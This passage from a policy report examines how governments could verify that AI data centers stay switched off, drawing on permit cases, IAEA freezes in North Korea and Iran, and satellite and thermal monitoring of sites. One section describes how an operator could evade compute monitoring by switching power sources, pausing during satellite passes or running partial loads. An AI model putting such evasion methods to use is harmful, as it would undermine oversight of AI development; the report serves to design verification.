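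On 5 November Core Scientific said its delivery dates hadn't changed, with Pecos due to begin in the first half of 2027. MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that both Texas sites had stormwater permits but lacked air permits for their backup generators. Lenders were asking for more detail about projects but hadn't changed their terms. ERCOT had included the Hunt campus in an upcoming grid stability study, which large sites must go through before they can energize. Under ERCOT's rules, though, being included in the study doesn't authorize a site to draw power.

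Later that month, Baxtel's *Core Scientific* listed a new state filing for a $1.3 billion building shell on the 285 MW Hunt campus. So Core Scientific was planning to build while ERCOT was withholding the kind of approval a site this size needs to start operating. The pause has caused the company some paperwork and uncertainty so far, but it has announced no delay. A pause lasting well into 2027 would test its plans much more severely.

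### Rules that reward switching on

Other rules encourage owners to start as soon as they can. Thailand takes a deposit from data center developers and refunds it as the site reaches the promised power use, so an owner who leaves the site idle doesn't get the money back. Texas's proposed standard contract for large power users may have a similar effect, because it would base a customer's minimum bill on the peak demand in the contract.

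Charges for unused capacity help grid operators by discouraging companies from reserving power they don't need. Requests to connect to ERCOT's grid total more than 474 GW, about five times its record demand, and many of those projects will never be built. But the same charges would penalize an owner who obeys the law by leaving a site idle while waiting for activation approval. A government that wanted both kinds of rule would have to suspend the charges and extend the refund deadline while a site waits for a decision.

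### What owners could claim after they have built

Data center owners would probably sue a government that let them build and then refused to let them operate. In the United States, a 1961 Supreme Court decision would work against them. It concerned a reactor near Detroit that received a construction permit before regulators had decided whether it would be safe to operate. Labor unions argued that the regulators should have decided this first. The Court disagreed, and pointed out that the company had long known it was building at its own risk and could lose all its money.

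Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions, momentum would shift from the public's side to the company's. The reactor got its operating licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted.

Owners could also argue that the refusal is a taking of their property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Courts usually weigh how much value the owner has lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took. A temporary refusal is hard to challenge on these grounds. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically count as a taking. A permanent refusal would be riskier for the government, especially if the building had no other use. An owner who could still rent the halls to ordinary cloud customers would have a weaker case.

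Whether a government owes compensation for restricting operation can also depend on what it said earlier. Germany extended how long its nuclear reactors could operate in 2010, then reversed the decision in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. Its constitutional court largely upheld the reversal, but found that companies deserved compensation for investments they made while they had reason to trust the extension, and for some of the electricity they had lost the right to produce. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

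A construction approval should therefore state that it gives no right to operate, and should list the grounds on which the government may later refuse permission. Adding such conditions is harder for sites already under construction, because many American states protect an owner who has started building from later changes in local rules. Texas generally holds cities and counties to the rules in force when the owner first applied. A state or national legislature would probably have to impose any new activation requirement on those sites, perhaps with some compensation for owners.

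### What an activation approval would contain

No existing permit covers all of this, but most of the parts appear in one permit or another. An approval for the 100 MW site might read as follows (the numbers are only examples).

1. The operator has declared 88,000 H100-equivalents in four named halls, with the model, serial number and location of every chip. It has also declared every power supply and network link. It may not install anything else, and must report each delivery or removal within seven days.
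2. The operator may run up to 20,000 H100-equivalents, all of them in Hall 1. The chips in the other halls must stay disconnected.
3. The operator may run existing AI models and ordinary cloud services. It may not train or fine-tune any model using more than 10²² FLOP.
4. Before start-up, inspectors will count the chips and check the meters, seals and monitoring equipment against a published list. The operator has 24 days to correct any faults. The site stays off until the verifier confirms in writing that it has passed every item.
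5. Until then, the operator may test the equipment only with diagnostic programs that the verifier has approved. It may not bring training data or model weights to the site or connect it to outside networks.
6. This approval ends after twelve months. If the verifier has not renewed it by then, the operator must stop.
7. The operator may replace a broken chip with another of the same model if it records the change. It needs a new approval to add computing capacity, open another hall, begin a different kind of work or transfer the site to another company.

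The 24-day correction period comes from ERCOT, which gives developers that long to fix their technical models of how a site will behave on the grid. By August 2026, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18 percent acceptable on first submission. An AI verifier should expect many honest mistakes in the first declarations, and would need to tell them apart from attempts to hide chips.

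A 12-month term is very short next to a reactor's 40 years, but a FLOP limit goes out of date much faster than a reactor does. Frequent renewal makes it harder for owners to borrow or to sign long contracts, such as Core Scientific's 15-year agreements with AMD, because they might have to stop operating the next year. A government could reduce this problem by approving the equipment for longer and reviewing only the permitted uses every year.

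The approval also has to bind the right company. In Hunt County, Core Scientific owns the campus and AMD is the tenant, and a third company might eventually run the models. If the approval named only the landlord, the company that decides what the computers run might have no obligations under it. Texas officials have asked for comments on a related question, whether to ban the transfer of their proposed grid contract to another company.

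The last clause is based on nuclear regulation. The owner of an American reactor can make minor changes without prior approval, as long as it keeps records and the changes don't noticeably increase the risk. More serious changes require a licence amendment. This works partly because a significant change to a reactor usually involves engineers, new parts and a shutdown, all of which an inspector can see. A data center that switches from answering questions to training a new model shows none of these signs.

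## What happened when inspectors had to verify that nuclear plants stayed off?

The closest precedents for checking that a data center stays off come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects nuclear sites. North Korea agreed in 1994 to stop running its plutonium plants, and Iran agreed in 2015 to stop enriching uranium at an underground site called Fordow. Both governments kept equipment that they could restart, so IAEA inspectors had to confirm that it stayed off. North Korea began restarting its plants after eight years, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow less than four years after the limits took effect.

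A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, most power plants use uranium with up to 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent.

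### Seals, cameras and design checks

Inspectors can't watch every room all the time, so they leave devices behind. The simplest is a seal. An inspector threads a loop of wire or fibre-optic cable through a lid, valve or door and closes the loop with the seal, so that nobody can open it without breaking the loop or the seal.

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes two types of seal. A passive seal has no electronics, but its number and unique markings make it hard to swap for a copy. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that constantly checks the loop and logs every opening and closing. Neither type can stop someone who is willing to be caught. Inspectors have to examine the loop and the container as well as the seal, because someone could cut through the back of the box without touching the seal.

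Cameras cover places that staff still need to enter. Where material would be hard to measure again, inspectors normally use two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera. They aim to maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record since they last measured the material. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took anything, so inspectors measure what is there to find out.

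Some instruments show directly whether a plant is running. A neutron detector outside a reactor's shielding tracks its power level, and sensors in the cooling system measure the water's temperature and flow, which show how much heat the reactor produces.

Inspectors also check that the plant's layout and equipment match the government's description. They keep a list of the essential equipment, the items that determine whether the plant can run and what it can do. They may repeat the check at any stage from construction until they have confirmed that the plant is permanently out of use. They can therefore visit before any nuclear material arrives, much as a verifier might visit a data center before its chips arrive.

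### How often inspectors need to look

The IAEA bases its inspections on how much material a bomb needs and how fast a government could turn that material into one. It calls this amount a "significant quantity" and sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more). For less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

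The conversion time is how long a government would need to make the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes the government has already built the necessary factories, tested its methods and finished the non-nuclear parts. The table compares these times with the IAEA's goals for detecting a diversion, as listed in its 2001 glossary. Those goals applied to countries where the IAEA hadn't ruled out undeclared nuclear work.

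| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The table shows that the two don't match for the most dangerous materials. A government could take plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection and finish making bomb parts before the next one.

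Inspectors save time by measuring only a sample of the items in a store. The IAEA's formula for the sample size is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D is the number that a cheater would have to empty to get a significant quantity, and β is the chance of missing the theft. If a store holds 1,000 containers with 1 kilogram of plutonium in each, a cheater would need to empty eight. Inspectors would have to measure 251 containers for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight, or 28 for a 20 percent chance.

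### North Korea's freeze

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors concluded that it had done so several times since 1989. North Korea then refused to let them inspect two suspicious sites and threatened to leave the treaty that bans it from making nuclear weapons. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, which promised it two reactors less suited to making bombs, and fuel oil until the reactors were ready.

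In return North Korea froze five facilities, most of them at Yongbyon, north of the capital. They were a small working reactor, the plant that made its fuel, a reprocessing plant and two larger unfinished reactors. Inspectors arrived on 23 November and within six days had confirmed that the three working plants were off and that construction of the other two had stopped, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998).

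Inspectors then stayed in the country continuously. They relied mainly on seals, which they checked often. North Korea wouldn't let them seal some areas, so they inspected these on 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. They photographed the unfinished reactors and returned a few times a year to compare the buildings with the photographs. According to an IAEA account of the last mission, fifteen cameras ran around the clock and inspectors worked in pairs for about two weeks at a time. North Korea had agreed to move equipment or do maintenance only while inspectors watched or under other arrangements with them.

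Maintenance made it harder to verify that the reprocessing plant stayed off, as it would at a data center. North Korea wanted to run the plant's mixing machines briefly each month so that they would still work if the deal collapsed. Inspectors watched these runs but couldn't be sure that there were no others. They proposed sensors to detect the motors' vibration and magnetic signals, and expected to install the sensors in mid-1998, more than three years after the freeze began.

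North Korea also refused to let the IAEA put instruments on its tanks of nuclear waste, limited access to some support buildings, and wouldn't say enough about the parts it had made for the unfinished reactors. It claimed to have made only half the graphite blocks for one of them, although American officials had expected that reactor to be finished in 1995. The inspectors were confident that the five facilities were off, but couldn't rule out that North Korea had more equipment elsewhere.

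The freeze left out a research reactor, a fuel store, two small research facilities and about 30 places with small amounts of nuclear material. Inspectors visited most of these facilities several times a year from 1996. A more serious gap appeared in October 2002, when the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program. The freeze covered plants for making plutonium, so its seals and cameras could have worked perfectly while such a program grew elsewhere.

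The United States and its partners suspended fuel oil shipments to North Korea, and the freeze on its nuclear plants ended within weeks. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes these events.

- On 12 December North Korea wrote that it would restart its plants, and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras.
- On 21 December it cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled the monitoring equipment there.
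- On 22 December it did the same at the pond that held more than 8,000 used fuel rods. The fuel plant and the reprocessing plant followed over the next two days.
- On 27 December it told the inspectors to leave. The last two were due to go on 31 December, 19 days after the first letter.

The inspectors watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall, then took the broken seals and the tapes back to Vienna. North Korea restarted the small reactor about two months later and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

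The freeze still kept North Korea from making plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. The two larger reactors it had been building fell apart during that time, and it never finished them. North Korea could quickly restart only the plants it had maintained.

### Iran's restart at Fordow

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 in exchange for relief from sanctions. For 15 years, it could enrich uranium only at its Natanz site. It kept 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow, a site inside a mountain. Iran could use some of these to make non-radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry, but it couldn't put uranium into any of them. Fordow therefore had something like an activation approval that allowed one use and forbade another.

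Iran put the removed centrifuges into storage at Natanz under continuous monitoring, and could take them out only to replace broken ones. Cameras also watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so Iran would have struggled to build replacements there in secret. Inspectors could ask to enter both enrichment sites every day, and an instrument on the pipes at Natanz measured how enriched the gas was. The monitoring was fairly cheap. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) puts the agency's extra work in Iran at €9.2 million a year. That is about 2 percent of what the Carnegie study estimates a one-year delay would cost the owner of a single 100 MW data center.

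The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. President Hassan Rouhani announced the restart of Fordow on 5 November 2019, and the plant was enriching uranium by 9 November. By January 2020 Iran was using all six groups of centrifuges there. On 31 December 2020 Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich to 20 percent there. It began on 4 January 2021, and the IAEA reported this to its members the same day (IAEA, *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow*, 2021). Three months later Iran was enriching to 60 percent at Natanz.

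At its unfinished reactor at Arak, by contrast, Iran had removed the vessel that would have held the fuel and made the vessel unusable. In November 2021, two years after Fordow restarted, inspectors found that Iran had not resumed building the reactor to its original design. Iran may have been less interested in Arak, but Fordow was also easier to restart, because that required only putting uranium into machines that were already there.

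The monitoring lasted slightly longer than the limits. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from the equipment added under the deal. As a compromise, the cameras kept running and Iran stored the recordings under seal, to hand over if the deal was revived. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months without seeing what it had recorded.

This arrangement soon broke down at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj. An attack in June 2021 destroyed one of the cameras, and inspectors never recovered its recordings. Iran blocked replacements until December while it investigated whether the attackers had used the cameras, an idea the IAEA rejected. Nobody outside Iran could be certain what the workshop had made in those six months.

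In June 2022, during a dispute over traces of undeclared uranium at three other places, Iran ordered the removal of the remaining 27 cameras installed under the deal, along with the enrichment monitor. About 40 cameras installed under Iran's older inspection agreement stayed, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment went back within three to four weeks, but that a longer gap would require much stricter inspections. The equipment did not go back within that time.

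Inspectors had far less access in Iran after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the attacks. This stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. Nobody outside Iran has verified where the stockpile is since the attacks. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). The IAEA told its members that month that it couldn't conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

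### What the inspectors detected and what they missed

Inspectors knew about every restart at a site they were monitoring, usually within days. But North Korea and Iran had announced the restarts in advance, so neither case shows whether seals and cameras would have caught a secret one. The evidence on that is indirect. Nobody has found signs that the frozen reactor at Yongbyon or the centrifuges at Fordow secretly made nuclear material while they were supposed to be off, and the inspectors had already caught North Korea in a false declaration about its earlier work.

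Detection didn't stop governments that had decided to restart. North Korea gave nine days' warning before it cut the first seals, and Iran gave four before it began enriching to 20 percent. The IAEA has no power to shut a plant. It can report a violation to its board and to the UN Security Council, and other governments then have to decide what to do.

The extra monitoring also depended on the political deal that created it. North Korea argued that the freeze was a matter between it and the United States, and that the IAEA therefore had no say in ending it. Iran called its extra cameras voluntary and removed them, but left those that its older agreement required. An activation law could avoid part of this problem by keeping the inspectors' rights in force even after the government refuses or withdraws permission to run a site. It could also treat a cut seal or a blocked camera as a violation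 in itself, so the verifier wouldn't have to prove anyone had used the chips.

Undeclared sites were much harder to find. An Iranian exile group revealed Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed Fordow in 2009, while Iran was still building it. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, which it said it had built after expelling inspectors for a second time in 2009. The IAEA now has to follow North Korea's program from outside the country. Even declaring a site may not help inspectors much. Iran declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the attacks began before inspectors could visit, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the site is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

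### Where data centers differ

Nuclear inspectors can often recover from a gap in their records because the material is still there. They can count fuel rods, weigh plutonium and wipe surfaces for particles left by past work. When Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, samples taken within days showed enrichment of up to 63 percent. Some of this evidence fades, but only over years. In the 1990s, the IAEA warned that delay was making the history of North Korea's reactor harder to reconstruct.

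Computation leaves no such material. If an operator ran a data center for a weekend while the cameras were off, inspectors could count the chips on Monday and find every one in place. They might find electricity records, or logs that the operator hadn't deleted, but the main product would be a file that somebody could have copied elsewhere. A short gap in monitoring is therefore a much bigger problem for a data center verifier than for the IAEA.

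Centrifuges, like AI chips, can do both permitted and forbidden work. The machines at Fordow, for example, could process either uranium or harmless isotopes. But uranium is easy to detect, and a gas sample shows how enriched it is. Inspectors could not similarly tell permitted from forbidden work by measuring a data center's heat and power use.

The time scale also differs. The IAEA's shortest conversion time is about a week, while the 100 MW site in the first section could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in four hours. Monthly visits would be of little use at an equipped site that could start at any moment, unless instruments monitored it between visits.

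Data centers are easier to verify than nuclear plants in one respect, because the chips are harder to move and hide than plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium would fit in a small bag, whereas the chips for a large training run fill many racks and take weeks to install. If an owner removed the chips, as Iran removed most of its centrifuges, a verifier would have far more time to notice a restart than if the chips were left installed and switched off.

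## Can outsiders tell whether a finished data center is running?

Outsiders can usually tell whether a large data center is running if nobody is trying to hide it. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site with 71 MW of computing equipment has to get rid of about 71 MW of heat at full power. The cooling units are mostly outdoors, where satellites can photograph them, and the gas engines or turbines that power some sites are hot and loud.

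The table lists what outsiders can observe without the operator's consent.

| Evidence | Connection to computing | How often outsiders can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling units, generators and substations in satellite photographs | Their size limits how much power the chips can use | Every few days for free, coarse images; often weeks or months apart for sharp ones |
| Turning fans and water vapor in sharp photographs | The cooling system is removing heat at that moment | Only in sharp, cloudless images |
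| Infrared images of engines and cooling units | A hot exhaust means an engine is producing power | During a drone or airplane flight, or when an infrared satellite passes |
| Electricity and gas records | Both rise with the amount of computing | Daily for some gas pipelines, every six months under one state law |
| Permits and company filings | They give the size of planned equipment | Once per application or announcement |

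Electricity records would be the best of these, because a meter measures use continuously, but utilities rarely publish one customer's readings. New Jersey passed a law in August 2026 that requires every data center to report its electricity and water use to the state every six months, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ high-density data center hit with $1 million fine*. Six months is a long gap for a site that could match GPT-4's training run in three and a half days. Gas data can be faster, because interstate pipeline operators in the United States publish the deliveries they schedule each day. A 100 MW gas plant burns roughly 20 million cubic feet a day, so one with its own pipeline connection would stand out in this data, but one that buys from a local gas company might not.

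A site is easiest to judge when it has no power, because an outsider can then be fairly sure it is off unless somebody brings in temporary generators. In November 2026, the finished buildings of Project Jupiter, a data center campus for Oracle in New Mexico, had no electricity because the state was still reviewing the air permit for their power plant, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026).

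### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI mainly works from the cooling equipment. Its analysts count the cooling units in a satellite photograph, identify their type and measure their fans. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Two formulas turn this into electrical power:

- Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
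- Total power = computing power × peak overhead ratio

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which must also be removed from the building. The default peak overhead ratio is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and each fan is 5.5 metres across. The model gives the towers a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW under standard industry conversions.

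The number of chips that this power can run depends on their type. Satellite images don't show the chips, so unless the company has disclosed the type, the analysts infer it from the owner and the date. For instance, they assume that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate, but the errors found so far are much smaller. Two estimates that Epoch AI could compare with the actual cooling capacity were nearly perfect, and others were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit this reference data, so these results probably overstate the model's accuracy.

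Epoch AI's general margin of error is a factor of 1.4 in about 80 percent of cases. If it estimates 100 MW of computing power, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. This is precise enough to tell a 20 MW site from a 100 MW site, but not to show that an operator has exceeded a 100 MW limit by 20 percent.

Misidentifying equipment causes bigger mistakes. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

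Analysts reduce these errors by comparing sources. For Abilene, they had six estimates based on company reports, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. Although Abilene is unusually well documented, the highest estimate was more than a third above the lowest.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Companies in China publish much less, so Epoch AI relied more on images to analyze Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. Its analysts recorded in a log why they judged each building to be running.

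In a satellite image from 11 June 2025, Building 1 looked finished and some of its cooling fans had colored smears. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. The smears meant the fans were turning. In March 2026 the analysts saw what looked like water vapor above the same building, which suggested that it was still running. Building 4 had cooling towers by then, but the analysts saw no vapor there and a crane still stood over it, so they didn't count it as running. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. Building 5 followed in August.

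The estimate of the site's computing power rose with each new building, from 42 MW to 87 MW and then 170 MW. These figures describe capacity, which the analysts add for each building on the day they judge it operational. However, spinning fans show only that a building is removing some heat. To estimate the number of chips, the analysts assume that about 76 percent of the racks are full, which is the reported rate for the surrounding district.

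Epoch AI had no signs that Building 2 was running, so it estimated the start date from a local government announcement that the building had passed a completion step around 23 September 2026. It allowed three months for installing servers, which gave a start date of 22 December. This method would have given the wrong answer if the owner had agreed to leave the finished building empty.

Even so, the evidence is good enough for broad comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If the estimate for Horinger were too low and the one for Colossus 2 too high, each by a factor of 1.4, Colossus 2 would still have about seven times as much capacity.

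The start dates are less precise. Building 4 could have reached full power at any time in the 68 days between the March and May observations. Its capacity is equivalent to about 22,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, that many H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 68 days, nearly five times the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Photographs show construction better than use

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a satellite image analyst, also finds that satellite images are better at revealing construction than operation. Construction changes large areas of land over months, so even occasional photographs reveal it. Once a site is finished, little changes outside. Cars show that staff are probably there, but staff would also be there to maintain an idle site.

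The study's first case is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, said the steel structures were complete. But a satellite image from 3 April showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. A verifier who relied on the company's announcements would have expected a working data center more than a year too early.

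Photographs taken during construction, before the roof hides the floor, can also show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Old images are often free. A recent, sharp one costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, which a government could easily afford but a local campaign group might not.

Infrared satellites may be better at showing whether a finished site is running. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to reveal useful heat patterns on buildings and cooling equipment, but it hasn't tested the idea and recommends it as a topic for research. The best heat evidence so far comes from aircraft flying much closer to the ground, and it is about the engines that power data centers.

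### Unpermitted turbines in Memphis

xAI began installing gas turbines at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis soon after announcing the project in June 2024. Residents noticed them, and by July a user of the social network X had posted satellite images of them. In August a nonprofit legal group, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2024), complained to the county health department that xAI was running turbines without permits.

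Finding out how many turbines were running took much longer. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Photographs from a chartered flight in April showed 35, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The city's mayor said that only 15 were in use. The law center then sent up a photographer with a thermal camera, and the images showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*.

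xAI replied that its temporary generators complied with the law. Officials cited an exemption that they said let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Southern Environmental Law Center said that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway. In June it threatened to sue, and xAI then removed the extra turbines. The county approved 15 on 2 July 2025, about a year after the first ones started.

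The thermal images showed whether the turbines were running, but not whether xAI needed permission. The permit history was also confusing. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. But the county had no permits on file that August, and *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that no turbine had a permit until July 2025. An outsider can therefore count the machines correctly and still misjudge whether the operator is breaking the rules.

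The same dispute soon arose across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI parked 27 turbines to power Colossus 2. In January 2026 the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone there and found 15 of them running, according to its article *'A different set of rules'*. Mississippi's regulator said that turbines on trailers counted as mobile and didn't need permits. A federal judge later rejected that argument when xAI tried to use it to get a lawsuit dismissed, according to Engadget's *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*. In July 2026 the company said it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines, according to Campbell (2026), *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*.

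The Southaven turbines that supply Colossus 2 stand apart from the data center, so someone who watched only its buildings would have missed them. A verifier therefore has to trace where a site's power comes from.

### Sixty-two generators in Vineland

In Vineland, New Jersey, DataOne is building a 300 MW data center. Its tenant, Nebius, rents the computing to Microsoft. DataOne ran the site on truck-sized gas generators without air permits for them. Simon (2026), in *REVEALED*, reconstructs much of what happened from a letter the company later sent to the state.

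- **July 2025:** The first generators arrive.
- **October 2025:** Sixteen start running. Neighbors begin complaining about noise the next month.
- **December 2025:** State inspectors visit but don't notice the generators.
- **February 2026:** Another 16 start. A resident raises the matter at a city council meeting after a farmer spots the machines in satellite images, according to Infobae's *Un centro de datos recibe multa de 1,1 millones de dólares* (2026).
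- **June 2026:** All 62 have now run. Thermal footage from a data company appears to show 25 operating late in the month.
- **29 July 2026:** State inspectors return and see the generators.
- **August 2026:** Floodlight flies a thermal drone beside the site and finds at least 45 running, as it reports in Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*.
- **22 September 2026:** The state fines DataOne $1.07 million.

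State inspectors took about nine months to notice the generators, and the fine came almost two months after that. A farmer using satellite images had noticed them first. The December visit suggests that going to a site doesn't help much if inspectors don't know what to look for.

DataOne said it would use the generators only until quieter fuel cells could replace them. It disagreed that they needed permits but agreed to apply. The state gave it 45 days to get permits or stop, and let the generators run in the meantime (Simon, 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*). In December all 62 were still running around the clock, according to New Jersey 101.5's *‘Jet engine’ noise from massive NJ data center prompts lawsuit*. The fine is less than what Microsoft pays Nebius every three hours, on average, under their five-year contract worth more than $17.4 billion.

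The case also shows that installed capacity can far exceed use. By the July inspection, the generators had run for a combined 46,000 hours or more. If every generator had run nonstop from the month it started, the total would have been roughly 200,000 hours. Someone who counted the generators in photographs and assumed constant use would have overestimated the electricity they produced at least fourfold.

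Even this limited use could have supported a lot of computing. Each generator is rated at 1,982 kilowatts, so 46,000 hours of running would yield at most about 91,000 megawatt-hours. If the site had the same overhead and chips as Abilene, with the chips again running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, that would be enough for 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about eleven times the computing used to train GPT-4. The generators may have produced less than their rated power, and some of it may have gone to construction or testing. The thermal images couldn't have shown how much power was produced or what it was used for, and the record of running hours came from DataOne itself.

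### What a hidden or partial restart would look like

None of these companies seems to have tried to hide the heat from its engines, but an operator breaking an activation approval might try to hide that its site was running. It could draw power from the grid instead of from noisy generators, or switch to fuel cells, which are quieter and cause less air pollution. It could also pause computing when imaging satellites pass overhead. Many of them pass at about the same time each morning, and chips can stop within seconds, so the operator would lose little computing time.

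An infrared image that shows heat can prove that equipment was running, but the absence of heat is evidence only about the moment the image was taken. If a verifier gets one clear image a week, at a time the operator can't predict, a two-day run has a 29 percent chance of appearing in it. In those two days the 100 MW site could do 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half the compute used to train GPT-4. Daily images would probably catch such a run if clouds didn't block the view.

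Drones can watch for longer, but somebody has to fly them nearby. According to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*, Floodlight's reporter needed a pilot's licence and legal airspace, and flew a drone over Southaven from the backyard of a resident across the street. A winter storm delayed the flight by about a week. Journalists can do this in Mississippi, but an American verifier probably couldn't do it in Inner Mongolia without China's consent. Rival countries would have to rely mostly on satellites to monitor each other, unless they agreed to let in each other's aircraft or inspectors.

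Partial use is harder to detect than a full restart. If an approval allowed 20,000 of the site's 88,000 H100-equivalents, the permitted chips would need about 16 MW of the 71 MW that all the chips would need. An outsider might notice if all the chips ran, but probably not if the operator ran 25,000. Counting the turning fans wouldn't help much, because running many fans slowly uses less electricity than running a few fast, and photographs don't show fan speed. At a site that should be off, 4 MW of computing might look like maintenance, but it could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about three days.

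Outsiders can't tell from heat what kind of work the chips are doing. Outside observation therefore works best when the approval requires the whole site to stay without power or cooling equipment, because any large activity would then be suspicious. If the operator is allowed to run some of the chips, or only certain programs, the verifier needs meters and inspectors inside.

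## How can inspectors on site confirm that a data center stays switched off?

Article VII of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, requires an operator to power off a site's chips if the treaty's technical body can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Inspectors, or equipment approved by the technical body, must then continually confirm that the chips stay off.

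At first, many data centers might have to stay switched off. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Checking that chips are off is easier because inspectors don't need to know anything about the computation. It also reveals less, since inspectors learn how many chips the operator has but nothing about its models or customers.

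*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when other methods leave doubt, since an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. But many sites have generators and batteries as well as a grid connection, so the power may have to be cut at several points. Someone also has to make sure the power stays off, possibly for years.

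The draft doesn't define "powered off", but it should, because a chip with no work to do still uses electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that an idle Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, drew 63 watts when cold and up to 96 watts just after a heavy job. An inspector who reads 96 watts therefore can't tell whether the chip is idle and warm or doing a little work.

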